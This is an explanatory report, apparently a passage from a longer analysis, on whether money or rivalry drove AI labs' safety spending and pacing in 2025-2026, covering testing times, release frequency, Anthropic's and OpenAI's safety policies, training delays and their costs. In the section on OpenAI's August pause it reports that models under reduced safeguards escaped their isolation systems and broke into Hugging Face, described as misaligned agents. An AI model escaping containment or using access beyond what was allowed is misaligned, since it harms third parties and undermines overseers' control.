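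Lawsuits do more to encourage safety where the harm is common and visible. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using consumer-protection law as an earlier case against Meta had done (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The threat of more such cases gives labs a reason to spend on age checks and on handling conversations about suicide, but a weaker reason to study whether a future model might deceive its makers.

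The direct cost of an incident can also be small for a company of this size. In August 2026 Fortune described a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. Even $10 million would be 0.1% of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue that quarter. Losing the trust of large customers would cost far more, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish business lost for that reason from business lost to ordinary competition.

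Anthropic's legal form also allows it to spend more on safety than the business case justifies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty does not set a minimum safety budget. Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal business to investors.

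### Whether richer labs spend more

The published figures are too few to show whether labs with more money or higher margins spend more on safety. Anthropic has the highest known margins and is the only large lab with a recent figure for safety computing, which costs it about $1.6 billion a year on the estimate above. Two percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would have been $100 million, but that figure is two years older than Anthropic's and covers one team, leaving out OpenAI's other safety work.

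The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, covers more companies but grades their practices rather than their spending. In its summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first in five of six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The panel also criticised Anthropic's military work. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the institute found the industry as a whole failing to deal with existential threats.

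Anthropic's first place is weak evidence that more money makes a lab safer. Anthropic had topped the index before, and its gross margin in 2025 was about 40%, no higher than OpenAI's. If funding decided the ranking, Google DeepMind should have been a stronger candidate, because it has Alphabet's profits behind it. Founders' priorities and business customers' needs are at least as likely to explain the result. A better test would follow the same lab over time. Anthropic's gross margin roughly doubled between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but the 6% share it devoted to safety was measured over a single week, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

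## What the labs did when speed and caution conflicted

How much a lab spends on safety does not determine whether it will hold back a dangerous model. Since 2025 the large labs have held back some models and released others early. When they explained these decisions, they often mentioned rivals but rarely money.

### Shorter tests and a code red

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the tests, blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests. The safety rules it published that month combine automated tests with in-depth reviews.

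Both explanations could be true. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days could easily miss such abilities, no matter how much of it is automated.

Google had far more money and was also criticised that spring. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish the model card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. TechCrunch reported that Google explained the delay by calling the release experimental. People were therefore using the model before they could see the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were short.

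OpenAI cited competition when it declared a "code red" in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that he postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week.

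That is plausible, since no lab develops a frontier model in ten days, though it can bring a launch forward. The reported orders concerned ChatGPT's speed and reliability, so the episode is good evidence that OpenAI was in a commercial hurry but only weak evidence that it compromised on safety. OpenAI also delayed advertising, a new source of income, to protect its existing income. The delay was short, as the company announced its first advertising tests in January.

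### More frequent releases

The labs now release flagship models more often. The table shows the average gap between main releases, excluding smaller updates such as GPT-5.1.

| Lab | Earlier period | Average gap | Later period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, March 2024 to May 2025 | 21 weeks | Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, May 2025 to April 2026 | 16 weeks |
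| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5, May 2024 to August 2025 | 21 weeks | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, August 2025 to March 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, February 2024 to November 2025 | 31 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, November 2025 to February 2026 | 13 weeks |

Google's later figure is a single gap, and the averages depend on which models are counted. Including Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cut Anthropic's later average to 12 weeks. But all three labs sped up, including Google, which does not need outside investors.

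Shorter gaps between releases don't have to mean shorter tests. A lab can test one model while it trains the next, and many of the recent releases were smaller steps that may need less checking. AI also does more of the labs' programming than it did in 2024. But the same delay matters more when the gap is shorter. An extra month of tests takes up a fifth of a 21-week gap and more than two-fifths of a ten-week one.

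### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take rivals' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

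Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its policy. Until February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other labs did, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine, in remarks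 that PC Gamer quoted, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei writes that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

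Other parts of the policy limit how Anthropic can use the argument about rivals. If the argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and a trust that oversees the company must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. This does not oblige it to pause, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that the company's new safety goals are not hard commitments either.

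Anthropic cited rivalry as its reason for rewriting the policy, but the old version had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. A company close to a threshold that triggers expensive requirements has a reason to revise them. Lack of cash is a poor explanation for the change, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month. It also risked its federal business that month by refusing the military's terms.

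### What OpenAI and Moonshot held back

OpenAI slowed model development in August 2026 for two reasons, which it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, its models had escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face. At about the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills.

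According to Axios, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also paused many research jobs involving Astra or cyberattacks until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Within two weeks, Epoch AI was reporting Astra's benchmark records.

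New monitoring may set OpenAI's research back more than the two-week pause did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%. If this applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do a sixth less work, equivalent to losing almost nine weeks a year. The monitoring probably covers only part of the research, but it is ongoing.

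OpenAI had other reasons to act. The victim of the break-in was another company, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits or government restrictions. How OpenAI organised its safety work was also in dispute that month. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

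Moonshot, a much smaller lab, gave up some capability in October 2026. The Next Web reported that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and did so in November. A developer cannot withdraw published weights or watch how people use them, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards it has. Somebody with enough skill and hardware could still retrain the model on the missing material. Moonshot probably lost little business from the change, because most customers don't choose a model for its hacking skills.

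### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delays

By the summer of 2026, many lab employees wanted a way for the labs to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI research.

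*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up the idea in September. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to build its own successors, which made progress much faster from about that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-level access, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators but left the two agreements to collective action.

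*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. They gave up little by agreeing, because he was asking for rules that would bind everyone. OpenAI has since taken a similar position in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which calls for collective action by the labs together with government measures that change their incentives.

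On 30 November Anthropic went further by itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on new capabilities.

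Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and he may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

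Sceptics suspect that the delay was convenient for Anthropic. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic also had a political reason to set an example, because Amodei was asking a newly elected Congress for laws to slow the whole industry.

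### What six weeks could cost

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for compute over 12 months. Six weeks of that is

$69.8 billion × 6 ÷ 52 = about $8 billion

The delay would waste less than this because not every machine would stand idle. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company's current models stay on sale, and its other research continues. On the earlier estimates, about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Final training runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute at the labs that Denain and Wu studied. At those shares, the postponed run would free capacity worth $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion over six weeks. The true amount could be higher, because a large run can use a far greater share of a lab's machines while it lasts than it does on average over a year.

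Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks. If the machines it had reserved for training could serve customers during the delay, it could buy less of this expensive capacity and save some money at first.

The larger cost comes when the next model reaches customers late. Suppose the new model would raise Anthropic's gross profit of $4.5 billion a month by a fifth. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.2 billion, and each month that Anthropic holds back a finished model would cost $0.9 billion. The pause in general release may therefore be the most expensive of the three steps, since Anthropic has already paid to develop the models it is holding back.

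Shareholders did not punish the company for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that Monday, after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. The rise added nearly $100 billion to the company's market value, many times what the delay could plausibly have cost. But the delay may not have caused the rise. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which investors could have read as a sign of a strong model.

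### How much time the delays gain

Anthropic's six-week delay of its training run may postpone dangerous AI capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will have better methods when the training run begins.

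The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. The table gives median estimates from Lifland and, in the last column, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
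|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent support for it. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. All the estimates assume that the waiting period stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

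In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but even the legal waiting period would provide only a few months. The benefit of Anthropic's own delay therefore depends mostly on the security and alignment work it finishes by January, and also on whether other labs delay too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, which fairly describes the commercial sacrifice even if it provides little of the extra time he hoped for.

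Amodei argues that safety practices spread between labs. When researchers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that a leading lab also pushes its rivals to race faster. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field.

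### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus in October, five weeks before it announced the delays. By Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus committed the company to accepting evaluators unilaterally but to slowing down only with the rest of the industry. Anthropic described AI that improves its own successors as the core of its business plan and warned investors that it would lose to rivals without it. In the November essay, Amodei asked for a legal limit on the speed of that process.

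The two positions are compatible if the limit applies to all labs, since Anthropic would then not fall behind by obeying it. They are harder to reconcile if Anthropic acts alone. Companies also use a prospectus to list risks cautiously, and a company that promises investors costly restraint may have to defend the cost. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic does tell investors it will not fully maximise profits.

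Public shareholders would struggle to overrule a costly delay. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly own an entity that holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

The founders' voting power protects whatever they choose to do, cautious or hasty, and they signed the compute contracts that make a slowdown expensive. Mowshowitz adds that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Voting power also doesn't stop customers from leaving.

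Other labs have similar protection. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Neither company has announced a delay like Anthropic's without an incident prompting it. Control by founders or a foundation may therefore allow caution, but it does not seem to be enough to produce it.

### Safety staff who left

Some of the people closest to these decisions think the labs have moved too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and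 Coxon spoke to them. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Amodei answers that a careful lab at the frontier can raise standards elsewhere.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

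David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

Neither company gave money or rivalry as a reason in these disputes. People who leave over safety are probably the most worried about it, so their views may not be typical. But the employees' statement in July shows that concern about speed extended well beyond the few who resigned. The dismissals at OpenAI may have been ordinary enforcement of confidentiality, but outsiders have not seen the evidence that would settle this. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other researchers more reluctant to talk to evaluators, which would harm safety.

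### Richer and poorer labs

If a lack of money caused haste, labs should have become more careful after raising some. The record is mixed.

| Date | Conduct | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Reports that OpenAI had cut testing time | OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's code red | Operating loss of $20.9 billion for the year |
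| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to hold risk down regardless of rivals | It had raised $30 billion 12 days earlier, but lost $1.7 billion that quarter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training and releases | It had just raised $117.6 billion and was close to breaking even |

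Only Anthropic's delays in November fit the theory well. The company made its stock market debut on 19 November, 11 days before the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). With about $249 billion in hand, it could afford to wait. But it had probably begun to plan the delay before its shares were trading, and in the preceding weeks it had faced more criticism from safety researchers and found that its misuse filters were not good enough.

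The labs' finances don't seem to explain the other cases. OpenAI reportedly cut testing just as it raised a record sum, and slowed down in a quarter when its losses exceeded its revenue. Anthropic weakened its policy soon after a large funding round. Google released models more often, as everyone else did, even though it had Alphabet's profits to support it. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a hacking test.

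Rivals and incidents explain the timing of the labs' decisions better than money does. OpenAI hurried after Google's release and stopped some work after the Hugging Face break-in. Money seems to matter mainly for how long a lab can keep up a costly delay once it has decided on one. Anthropic's January deadline could separate the influence of money from that of rivalry. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still extends its delay, its cash will have given it real freedom to wait. If it starts training on time with its security work unfinished, rivalry will be the more likely reason, because Anthropic can easily pay its bills.
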